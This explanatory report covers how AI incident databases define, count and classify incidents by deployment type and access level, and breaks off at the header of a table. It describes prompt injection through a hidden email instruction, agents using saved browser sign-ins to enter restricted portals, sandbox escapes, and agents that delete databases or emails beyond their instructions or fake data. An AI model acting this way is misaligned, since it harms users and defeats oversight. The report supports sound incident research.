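# Which kinds of deployed AI systems appear in documented incidents, and how far their access explains it

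## What counts as a production incident, a deployment type and an access level

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system leads to harm. Journalists, researchers, companies and public bodies report these events, and several organisations gather the reports into incident databases with stated rules for what they include. Some kinds of product appear in these databases far more often than others. One possible explanation is access, because a coding tool that holds the password to a company's database can destroy the database, while a chat window can only describe how to do so. Another is exposure, which is the amount of use in which a given harm could have occurred. A product with more users has more chances to fail. Weighing these explanations requires settled terms, because the databases define "incident" differently.

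### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wrote definitions that later researchers have borrowed. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, its use or a malfunction causes, directly or indirectly, one of four classes of harm:

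- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". What separates the two is whether the harm happened.

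*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines its four classes of harm broadly. It places psychological harm under health, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation under harm to property. A shop that loses money because its chatbot quoted the wrong price has therefore had an incident. The paper also counts misuse as use, whether or not the user intended it. Near misses, events that could have led to an incident but did not, are classed as hazards. An example is an agent that begins to delete a live database but is stopped in time by a colleague.

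A production incident is an event in which an AI system in real use harmed a real party. This definition is narrower than the OECD's, which also covers harm from development alone. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. Such an event involves no deployed product, so it provides no evidence about which products fail.

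### Four events that often share one count

Realized harm is damage that a real person or organization suffered, such as lost files or a payment to a stranger. Lists of AI incidents often mix it with three other things. In a demonstrated attack, a researcher shows that someone could make a shipped product fail, but there is no known victim. A test failure happens while a developer is trying out its own system, usually in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). In the third case, the system only produces a bad answer, and a person acts on it.

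*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorts 199 reported incidents by the evidence behind them. Of these, 72 were harm in the wild, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 came from threat reports about attack campaigns. Counting all 199 as real-world harm would overstate it almost threefold.

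Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found a similar divide in 487 records. Of these, 285 were research demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures, and only 5 of those involved realized harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Kumar and colleagues warn that the share of harmful events in such a collection therefore depends mostly on how many researchers' findings it includes. They classify strictly, coding a 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as demonstrated because no source documents a harmed customer, even though a paper about it used the words "real-world exploit".

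Kumar and colleagues record in separate fields whether a person acted on bad output and whether anyone came to harm. The AI agent acted in 380 of their 487 records, and a person acted on the system's output in 36. Of those 36, 31 involved realized harm. That share probably reflects selection, since a wrong answer that everyone ignored rarely makes the news. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between chatbots, which often cause harm through users who act on their outputs, and agents, which can cause it directly. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of their records as debatable on this distinction.

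Tests can also harm outsiders. One research demonstration in the registry ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, and in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such events cause actual harm, but the system is not in ordinary use, so they belong in a separate category from production incidents.

### Deployment types and AI agents

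A deployment type is the kind of product and setting in which people use a model. One model can sit behind several of them. Seven types cover most of the record:

| Deployment type | What it does | What it commonly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | Answers questions and drafts text on any subject | What the user types or uploads, often web search |
| Customer-service assistant | Answers a company's customers in the company's name | Help pages, order records, sometimes refunds |
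| Email or personal assistant | Sorts, drafts and sends messages, manages a calendar | A mailbox, contacts, a calendar |
| Coding agent | Writes, changes and runs software | A code repository (a project's store of files), a command line, sometimes a database |
| Browser agent | Visits websites and fills in forms for its user | Whatever the browser can open |
| HR tool | Screens job applicants or handles staff matters | Applications, personnel records |
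| Other enterprise tool | Searches company documents or automates a business process | Company files, customer records, workflow software |

Published classification schemes differ. Staufer and colleagues divide 30 products into chat applications with agentic tools (12), browser-based agents (5) and enterprise workflow agents (13), whereas Wang and colleagues use ten settings and Kumar and colleagues use twelve "attack surfaces". Wang and colleagues call Anthropic's Claude Code a coding agent, for example, but Staufer and colleagues list it with the chat applications because it can do general tasks through code. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to its deployment type, so it is safer to sort each event by what the system was doing when the harm occurred.

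Kumar and colleagues exclude non-generative software that makes eligibility or ranking decisions, including conventional HR tools that score job applicants. That exclusion alone can leave a catalogue of agent failures with few hiring cases.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool here is a function, such as one that sends a message or runs a command. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the program stops it.

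Coding agents and browser agents work this way by definition, and products of the other types may or may not. Some researchers use stricter criteria. The index of Staufer and colleagues includes only systems that can make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and that have write access to a computer. An assistant that only looks things up and summarises them would not qualify.

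### Access levels, credentials and untrusted content

Access level describes what a system can reach and do. Four levels are enough for most comparisons:

1. Text only: the system sees what its user gives it and returns text.
2. Read private data: it can open a mailbox, a repository or company files, but cannot change them.
3. Write or send: it can edit records, publish, or send messages in someone's name.
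4. Execute: it can run commands on a computer or complete transactions such as a payment.

This is a working scale, not a published standard, and a higher level does not always include the lower ones. A customer-service assistant, for example, may be able to issue refunds but not open anyone's mail. Reading and sending are also not always separate. In four of the attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the product's interface displayed an image in the agent's reply, and loading the image sent private data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

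A more serious difficulty is that incident reports seldom describe access. Kumar and colleagues created a field for tool access but had to enter "unknown" in all 487 records. Anyone who applies the scale to past events must therefore infer the access level, from the product's documentation where possible. Inferring it from the damage would guarantee a correlation between severe harm and high access.

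Access also differs from autonomy, which is how much a system does without human approval. An agent that can pay bills but needs approval for each payment has the highest access level but little autonomy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the OECD's definitions to agents and lists excessive tool access, meaning more tools than the task needs, among the possible causes of an incident.

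Much of a system's access comes from credentials, which are the passwords, keys, tokens and signed-in sessions that let it act on an account. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A service generally checks the credential and not who or what is presenting it, so an agent with an employee's key can do whatever the key allows the employee to do. The risk of giving an agent a command line therefore depends on which credentials the agent has. An agent with none can still damage the machine it runs on, but if it has the key to a live customer database, it can also delete the customers' records.

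Untrusted content is text that a system reads but that its user did not write. It includes incoming emails and web pages, and Wang and colleagues add support tickets, documents, the output of other tools and the agent's own stored memory. Such text is a particular problem for language models because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text as one stream of words. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but nothing in the stream forces a model to treat an email as information rather than instructions.

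Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The user cannot see the instruction, but the model reads it and, if the injection works, forwards the contract. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user is the attacker.

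A no-attacker failure is harm that an agent causes during ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it fail. Text from outside can still mislead the model in these cases. Wang and colleagues took 208 test sessions that had ended in harm and had the model choose again at the harmful step, with one element changed. Removing an attacker's text at least halved the rate of harm in 13 sessions. Removing a third party's text at least halved it in 21 sessions that involved no attacker.

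Browser access combines several access levels. When a person signs in to a website, the site usually stores a token in the browser, which the browser sends with each later request so that the person need not type the password again. An agent working in the same browser sends the same token, so it can read the user's webmail, post under the user's name and buy goods with a stored card, although nobody granted it these powers individually. Every page it visits is also untrusted content. A chat assistant with web search, by contrast, mainly retrieves and summarises pages. Staufer and colleagues rate browser agents as the higher risk, citing their direct transactions and their ability to run in the background.

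Wang and colleagues offer some experimental support for the point about sessions. They built an offline copy of a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals, and ran agents based on five models on it. The agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 sessions on control versions without the suspected cause. The results show that models will readily use a sign-in they find, but 15 sessions in one simulated portal can't establish how often this happens in real browsers. An agent in a fresh browser profile, with no accounts signed in, would have had no saved sign-in to use.

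### One mistake in four products

An invented case shows how access changes the outcome of a single error. A wholesaler has two customers with similar names, Marlow Dental and Marlow Dental Supplies. Its staff use the same model in four products, and in each one the model confuses the two customers. Wang and colleagues would label the cause "wrong target", which covers acting on the wrong recipient, account, database or amount.

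The office manager pastes notes on both customers into the chat assistant and asks for a payment reminder to Marlow Dental. The draft demands £4,000 that the other customer, Marlow Dental Supplies, owes. She notices and corrects the error, so the event is at most a near miss. If she had posted the letter, any harm would have come from a person acting on bad output.

An email assistant has access to a user's mailbox and permission to send messages. She asks it to send Marlow Dental its statement, and it attaches another customer's statement instead. Marlow Dental can now read that firm's finances, and she has no reliable way to recall the message.

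A developer at a wholesaler asks a coding agent to clear some old test orders for Marlow Dental. The agent has a credential for the live database and deletes the real orders of Marlow Dental Supplies instead. Whether the wholesaler can recover the deleted orders depends on its backups.

The browser agent receives a request to refund Marlow Dental £4,000 through the wholesaler's online bank, where the manager has already signed in. It picks the wrong payee and confirms the payment, which looks to the bank like one made by a customer.

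All three actions by the agents are production incidents and no-attacker failures. The example assumes that every product makes the same mistake, so it shows how severe the mistake would be in each product but not how often each would make it. An attacker could also try to cause the confusion deliberately, using a fake invoice that gives one customer's details as the other's. Some of the four products would be easier to reach this way than others. The chat assistant would receive the invoice only if the manager pasted it in, whereas anyone who knows her email address could get it to the email assistant by sending it to her.

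## Choosing the incident records

No public record covers all the events described above. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor hold reports about AI of every kind, including software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to AIID's entries, and several smaller collections cover only AI agents. The inclusion rules of these sources differ so much that the products that fail most often are different in each.

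### The general databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs AIID. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors check that a report describes a specific event, that an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, that harm occurred or nearly occurred, and that at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not decide whether the claims are true, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

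Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), but 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions counted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most were news articles, with some legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. AIID held 1,505 records on 17 June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). By late September its front page showed an incident numbered 1697, but the database may hold fewer incidents than that, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

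The OECD classes near misses as hazards, but AIID counts them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. A voice-cloning scam qualifies if a bank employee stops the customer from paying, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. AIID would therefore normally have no entry for an agent blocked by its own permission check, so it can't show how often built-in safeguards work. Editors also normally exclude service outages, errors confined to testing, and security demonstrations that harmed nobody.

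AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Its team curates it by hand from public sources and accepts submissions from anyone. It held 2,249 records on the same day in June 2026, up from 905 in May 2024. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it includes controversies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 2024 version and found entries about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and about journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. They doubted that either would count as an incident under every definition. The same version had fields for each system's sector, country and purpose, which AIID lacked, so AIAAIC was easier to search by industry. AIID had a field for the people harmed, while AIAAIC's data on harms was available only to paying members at the time.

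The third database is a monitor compiled mostly by software. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and write the summaries. The OECD does not verify the underlying news reports. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, which inflates the count for stories that stay in the news.

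Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in mid-2026. A later OECD listing, which includes an entry from 29 September 2026, shows about 17,991 incidents and hazards combined. Some entries describe general patterns or possible vulnerabilities, although the rules call for specific events. The monitor is better suited to measuring media attention than the frequency of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it this way, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage.

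The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels AIID's records by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. These labels can help with comparing severe and minor events, but any event missing from AIID is also missing from the tracker. Treating the two as separate sources would count the same events twice.

### Collections that cover only agents

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has the most detailed coding of the agent-only collections. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors' posts, court records and the general databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record had to have a source that the team had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that supported it. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. A second person checked all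 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent.

AIR includes generative systems and physical autonomous systems such as vehicles. It excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of bias in a model's output, and non-generative software that makes eligibility or ranking decisions. It also excludes text-only jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its rules, unless a concrete security or safety control failed.

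The records draw on 17 kinds of source, but a few websites supply a large share of them. In 336 of the records, a generative system itself took the action. Ten websites supplied 170 of these, and one security blog, Embrace The Red, supplied 75. Without those ten sites, the share of records with realized harm rises from 24% to 40%. On the registry's website, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Enkrypt AI warns that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Enkrypt AI also develops methods for attacking agents to test them, and Kumar and colleagues, who list the software company Anaconda as their employer, use AIR's records to design such tests. People who do this work have an interest in agents looking risky, but each record includes a quotation that lets readers check the claim.

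ROGUE-AI is the catalog that Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University used for their replications. Of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, 199 met the team's eligibility rules. An event qualifies if an agent based on a language model caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal by acting through a tool. Demonstrations on shipped products and vendors' own evaluations count, but events on research prototypes do not. The rules also exclude chatbots that give dangerous advice without using a tool. The team rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, so a developer can test whether a new model makes the same mistake.

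METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. An agent that deleted the wrong database because it was confused would not qualify.

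Eighteen of the 44 incidents come from METR's own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Twenty-one of the 24 appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. That concentration reflects what Anthropic publishes, so it can't be used to rank the companies. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

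### How the inclusion rule decides the answer

Suppose a rejected job applicant sues an employer over software that scored her application. AIID can include the case because Atherton and McGregor accept harmful rankings and automated decisions as causes, and interference with civil liberties as a harm. The OECD's monitor can include it too, because the OECD's definition covers breaches of labour rights. AIR can include it only if the software was generative, so someone who compared hiring tools with coding agents in AIR alone might wrongly conclude that hiring tools are safe.

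AIR includes attacks on email assistants, such as the one on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in 2025. AIID's editors would normally leave out such a demonstration because nobody came to harm, so a buyer who looked only at AIID might miss a proven weakness in a product on sale. However, more than half of AIR's entries are demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities, and counting them all as harm would overstate the harm that occurred.

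The choice of record therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Where to start | What will be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Has an AI agent of this kind harmed anyone? | AIR, limited to realized harm | Incidents that nobody disclosed |
| Has anyone shown how to attack this product? | AIR, including demonstrations | Products that researchers have not studied |
| Have people complained of harm from a hiring or scoring tool? | AIID and AIAAIC | Disputes that drew no publicity |
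| Is media coverage of a type of harm growing? | The OECD monitor | Harm that the news ignores |
| Which of AIID's incidents were most severe? | The MIT tracker | Anything outside AIID |
| Would a current model repeat a known failure? | ROGUE-AI | Events first reported before 2025 |
| Do agents knowingly exceed their instructions? | METR's list | Honest mistakes |

Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 edition expands AIID's product labels for AI agents, coding assistants and enterprise systems, but does not require editors to relabel older records. A count based on those labels could therefore show a sudden rise in agent incidents that is partly due to the change in labels.

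### Errors, overlap and units

The most thorough published accuracy check covers ROGUE-AI's 253 incidents. Software agents compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 as recorded. Another 76, or 30%, needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. The agents could not confirm 7, and the sources contradicted 2.

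One of those 2 began with a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. The small number of contradictions suggests that news reports of agent incidents are seldom wrong about the basic event, at least where a better source exists to check them. The details are much less reliable, so an auditor who needs to know which model was running, or how many records it deleted, should open the original source.

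Overlap between databases gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from AIID. Six incidents appeared in both, which is 20% of the 30 distinct incidents. The sample is too small to estimate the overlap between the whole databases, but each one missed incidents that the other recorded, so it makes sense to search both.

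Searching by keyword also misses cases. The same team retrieved 979 possible agent incidents from the two databases, using product names and existing labels as well as the words "agent" and "bot". It then read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not retrieved, and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, compared with 695 in the study's final collection.

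Even an accurate record does not always represent one harmful event, so a count of records can't stand in for a count of victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a person in the United States to self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories about many users. The composite stories raised the estimated number of harmful conversations to between 10,014 and 110,025. AIR has a similar problem because Kumar and colleagues give an entire attack campaign one record, however many organisations it hits.

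### How incidents become public

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass before it reaches a database. If the wholesaler's email assistant sends one customer's statement to another, somebody must notice the mistake and recognise that the assistant made it, not the office manager. A record of it must survive and reach someone willing to report it, though the wholesaler has good reason to apologise privately and say nothing more. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the inclusion rule. If half of the incidents reaching each of these six filters passed it, only 1 in 64 would appear in the database.

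Journalists are more likely to report events that are sudden, dramatic and obviously linked to AI, and those with English-speaking victims. They seldom report slow harm spread over many people, such as when a credit-scoring model lowers the scores of people in certain postcodes. This bias can also distort comparisons between products with different levels of access.

Incidents that do become public can take a long time to appear. In October 2024 a student in Zürich stabbed three young boys. AIID added the attack in September 2026, based on a news report about the trial, which said that the indictment described his use of ChatGPT in the planning. Database entries can also lag behind news reports. An Australian broadcaster reported on 14 August 2026 that an AI note-taking tool had added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record, and AIID's entry dates from 18 September. Around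 the same time AIID added a case from Kansas that a local station had reported in 2022. All of these databases will therefore undercount incidents in the most recent months, so a fall in the latest figures is weak evidence of improvement.

AI developers see many events that outsiders do not. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites. Mills relied on unnamed sources. The figure includes failed and successful attempts, both in internal testing and in the real world, and some of the tests resembled deliberate efforts to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

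The scale of testing helps to explain such a large number. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If models misbehaved in 5% of 400,000 runs, that would produce 20,000 incidents. The public databases also count in much larger units. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but under AIR's rules the whole attack would be one record. For these reasons, it would be misleading to add the Axios figure to a database total, or to divide one by the other to estimate how many production incidents go unreported. The Axios figure does show that the developers hold a great deal of evidence about their models' behaviour that outsiders can't yet examine.

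### Legal duties to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could eventually fill some of these gaps, but the current ones are narrow. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A provider is the company that develops a model or system or puts it on the market, so this rule doesn't cover businesses that only use one of these models. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident, which leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

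The AI Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, and the organisations that use them to report incidents to national authorities. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to hiring tools, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

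California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is in force, but it applies only to a few companies that develop the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similarly narrow and does not take effect until January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

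None of these AI laws therefore requires an ordinary business to report that its coding agent deleted customers' orders. If an email assistant sends personal data to the wrong person, data-protection law may require a report, but a privacy regulator has no particular reason to record which AI product was involved.

The AI laws also do not guarantee that the public will learn of the incidents companies report. California and New York do not require publication, and the EU's authorities have no mandate to combine their reports or release them. The incident databases will therefore continue to depend on voluntary disclosure, which rarely includes what an investigator most needs. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It could help explain why an agent deleted a database, but companies may consider it too sensitive to publish.

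## Sorting the records by deployment type and counting them

A coder, who may be a person or a program, has to label the records before anyone can say which products fail most often. The coder first decides what counts as one event and merges the duplicates, then labels each event by deployment type, access level, whether it was realized or demonstrated, and whether there was an attacker. Any of these choices can change the ranking of products, so the coder should write down the rules before looking at the totals.

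### One record for each event

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a company's live database. The deletion appears in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as *Incident 1152*, in the OECD's monitor as *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), and in AIR and ROGUE-AI. Pooling the four sources without merging duplicate entries would count it four times. Matching by exact date would not link the AIID and OECD entries, because they date it to 18 and 19 July respectively.

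Kumar and colleagues searched for duplicate records using shared identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A person then reviewed every proposed match. When criminals exploit a weakness that researchers have already published, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and requires a separate judgment about whether anyone was harmed.

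In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three general databases to compare AI incidents with companies' financial filings. They removed OECD records that described no actual harm, grouped the records of each event, and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. Counting them this way matters for hiring tools, because one dispute can produce news for years. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, so a pooled total mostly reflects what news outlets chose to cover.

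One announcement can also cover several events. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system deployers*, a page that lists incidents by who was running the system, has three entries from this disclosure. Three is correct when counting events, because each entry describes a different model compromising a different company.

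### One deployment type for each event

The system labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can't be used as deployment types because they overlap. The Replit deletion has five labels, including "LLM-integrated code assistant", "AI agent systems" and "Enterprise AI systems". Two incidents in which OpenAI's Codex coding agent reportedly deleted a user's files or database appear under both "Chatbots" and code assistants. Adding up the labels would count these deletions under chat assistants as well as coding agents.

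AIID's deployer field is also unreliable for this purpose. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for one incident it lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers. They therefore identified each deployer from the incident record and the articles it cites.

The agent catalogs use schemes closer to the seven deployment types, but neither covers all of them. The table matches each type to the nearest label in AIR and ROGUE-AI:

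| Deployment type | AIR's attack surface | ROGUE-AI's setting |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | Consumer chatbot | None |
| Customer-service assistant | None | Customer-facing |
| Email or personal assistant | None | Personal assistant |
| Coding agent | Coding agent | Coding |
| Browser agent | Browser agent, computer-use agent | Browser |
| HR tool | None | None |
| Other enterprise tool | Enterprise assistant | Enterprise, cloud operations |

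Five of AIR's remaining surfaces describe parts or arrangements of agents: tool servers, agent frameworks, plug-ins, memory stores and multi-agent systems. The other two surfaces are autonomous operations and "other". ROGUE-AI's remaining settings are the tool supply chain, payments and trading, multi-agent systems, and developers' evaluations. Neither scheme has a label for HR tools, so an incident with a generative hiring assistant would probably be counted only in the enterprise group.

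The OECD's monitor sorts records by business function, the part of an organisation that the system serves, such as human resources or customer service. This is the most useful of the three schemes for finding hiring cases, but it reveals less about access because one department may use both a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that edits personnel files.

AIR's coders can give a record several surfaces, whereas ROGUE-AI's choose one setting. Suppose a malicious plug-in makes a coding agent leak a password. AIR's coders can list the event under both coding agents and plug-ins, so its totals by surface may add up to more than its 487 records. If ROGUE-AI's coders choose the tool supply chain, its count for coding agents will be one lower. For comparing products, the type should again follow what the system was doing, and the faulty plug-in should go in a separate field. Enkrypt AI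 lets visitors filter AIR by surface and open the records behind each result, so they can relabel the ones that matter to them.

### Access, outcome and attacker

Access is the hardest label to assign. AIR's field for tool access reads "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of those records, the sources also contain no information about whether safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues didn't analyze how much authority an agent had or how reversible its actions were, because they lacked the information. A reader therefore can't use AIR to compare incident counts across access levels.

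A coder can reduce this problem by recording the access a system had and the access it used in separate fields. Only the first field is suitable for testing whether access explains harm, because access inferred from the damage would automatically rise with the damage. Coders also need to be able to enter "unknown".

Each outcome is labeled realized or demonstrated, as defined earlier. Allegations need a third label because AIID includes claims that no court or investigator has confirmed.

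A first count only needs to record whether an attacker was involved, but the more detailed labels of Wang and colleagues are worth keeping. They distinguish attackers who write content that an agent reads, those who supply a malicious component, those who talk to the agent directly, and those who own the agent. The last group needs separate treatment. In one AIID entry, a ransomware operator reportedly used Cursor's coding agent to help break into several organisations. The agent did what its user wanted, so the incident is little evidence of the danger to a company that gives the same agent access to its own code.

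### Six entries coded

The codes below for six AIID entries are based on AIID's titles and summaries, with details from ROGUE-AI where available. "Unknown" means a coder would need to read the underlying reports.

| AIID entry | Deployment type | Access | Outcome | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1152: Replit agent deletes a live database | Coding agent | Execute | Realized | No |
| 1039: Cursor's support bot invents a login policy | Customer-service assistant | Unknown | Realized | No |
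| 1542: OpenClaw agent deletes a user's emails | Email or personal assistant | Write or send | Realized | No |
| 1584: Meta's layoff process allegedly selects staff on leave | HR tool | Unknown | Alleged | No |
| 1680: Attacker exploits Cline's issue-sorting workflow | Coding agent | Unknown | Realized | Yes |
| 1707: OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | Browser agent | Unknown | Realized | No |

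The Replit case is the simplest to classify. Wang and colleagues record that the agent had production credentials, so its access classification doesn't depend on the damage it caused.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* involves Cursor, a coding tool, but the system that failed was a support bot, so the company's name could mislead someone classifying the record. The reported harm was that customers cancelled their subscriptions because of what the bot told them. Although a written reply did the damage, the bot's access may not have been limited to text, since it may have been able to look up customers' accounts without this affecting the outcome.

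The OpenClaw entry shows why outcomes can't be coded from titles alone. In AIID's title, the agent "tried" to delete emails, which sounds like a near miss, but Wang and colleagues record that it deleted more than 200. The user had told it only to suggest deletions. That instruction would have been unnecessary if the agent could not delete anything, so "write or send" is a reasonable code for its access.

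For the Meta entry, AIID lists an internal assistant, a productivity scoring system and a performance ranking system among the tools involved. One of them may have had much more influence than the others, or managers may have made the final decisions. Either way, the event belongs under HR tools because of what Meta used the systems for. The claim that the process disproportionately selected people on protected leave is unconfirmed, so the outcome remains alleged.

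The agent in the Cline case sorted reports from users of a coding tool. "Coding agent" is the closest type because, although the agent was not writing software, it worked inside a software project, and the attacker reportedly published an unauthorised version of the product. The attacker was an outsider, so the case is evidence about the risk to a company that runs such an agent.

The Medicare case is the hardest to classify. The phrase "during research task" in AIID's title could refer to a customer's request or to OpenAI's own research, and only a customer's request would make it a production incident. The deployment type is also uncertain, although Wang and colleagues rebuilt the event with an agent that used a browser's saved sign-in. Classifying the outcome depends on whether unauthorised access to a portal that holds statistics is itself a harm. The table lists it as one because the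 Australian government had to investigate, but a stricter coder might not.

A coder should mark such cases as debatable and count them both ways. Kumar and colleagues did this for their 113 debatable records. Under the original labels, 33% of records where the agent acted involved realized harm. Excluding the 113 changed this to 32%, and reassigning them in the most extreme ways gave 27% or 42%. That range covers only doubts about who acted, so the full uncertainty is larger.

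### How far coders agree

Two coders may label the same record differently, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ). It corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because two coders who both write "no attacker" for almost every record will often agree, even if neither reads the records.

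Two language models from different companies independently labelled ROGUE-AI's incidents. Wang and colleagues report that the models' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm to 0.88 on the type of attacker. The models disagreed on at least one label for 134 incidents, and a third model settled most of these disagreements. One of the researchers then checked the final attacker and root-cause labels for 30 random incidents and agreed with all of them.

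The team also had the third model relabel the 72 incidents of harm in the wild without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed with the earlier labels on whether an attacker was present in 66 incidents (92%) and on the root cause in 55 (76%). The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. Chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement on the attacker label, because most of these incidents had no attacker, and about 21% on the root cause, which has many possible values.

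These values are good enough for comparing large groups, but a difference of two or three incidents between deployment types could easily come from the labelling. Kappa also can't detect an error that both models make. They read the same summary of each incident, so if it named the wrong product, both would probably repeat the mistake.

AIR has no kappa score because its second check was not independent. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement between two models at 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer. Identifying who was running a system appears to be harder than identifying the type of risk, so the deployment type is worth checking by hand in any record used for a purchase or an audit.

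### Which settings appear most often

ROGUE-AI provides the most useful published count by product because each of its 199 incidents has one setting and one root cause. The table's "other" column combines the four rarest causes: disregarded instructions, invented facts, failed attempts to recover from an error, and manipulation in conversation.

| Setting | Injected instructions | Malicious component | Wrong target | Unchecked authority | Goal overreach | Other | Total |
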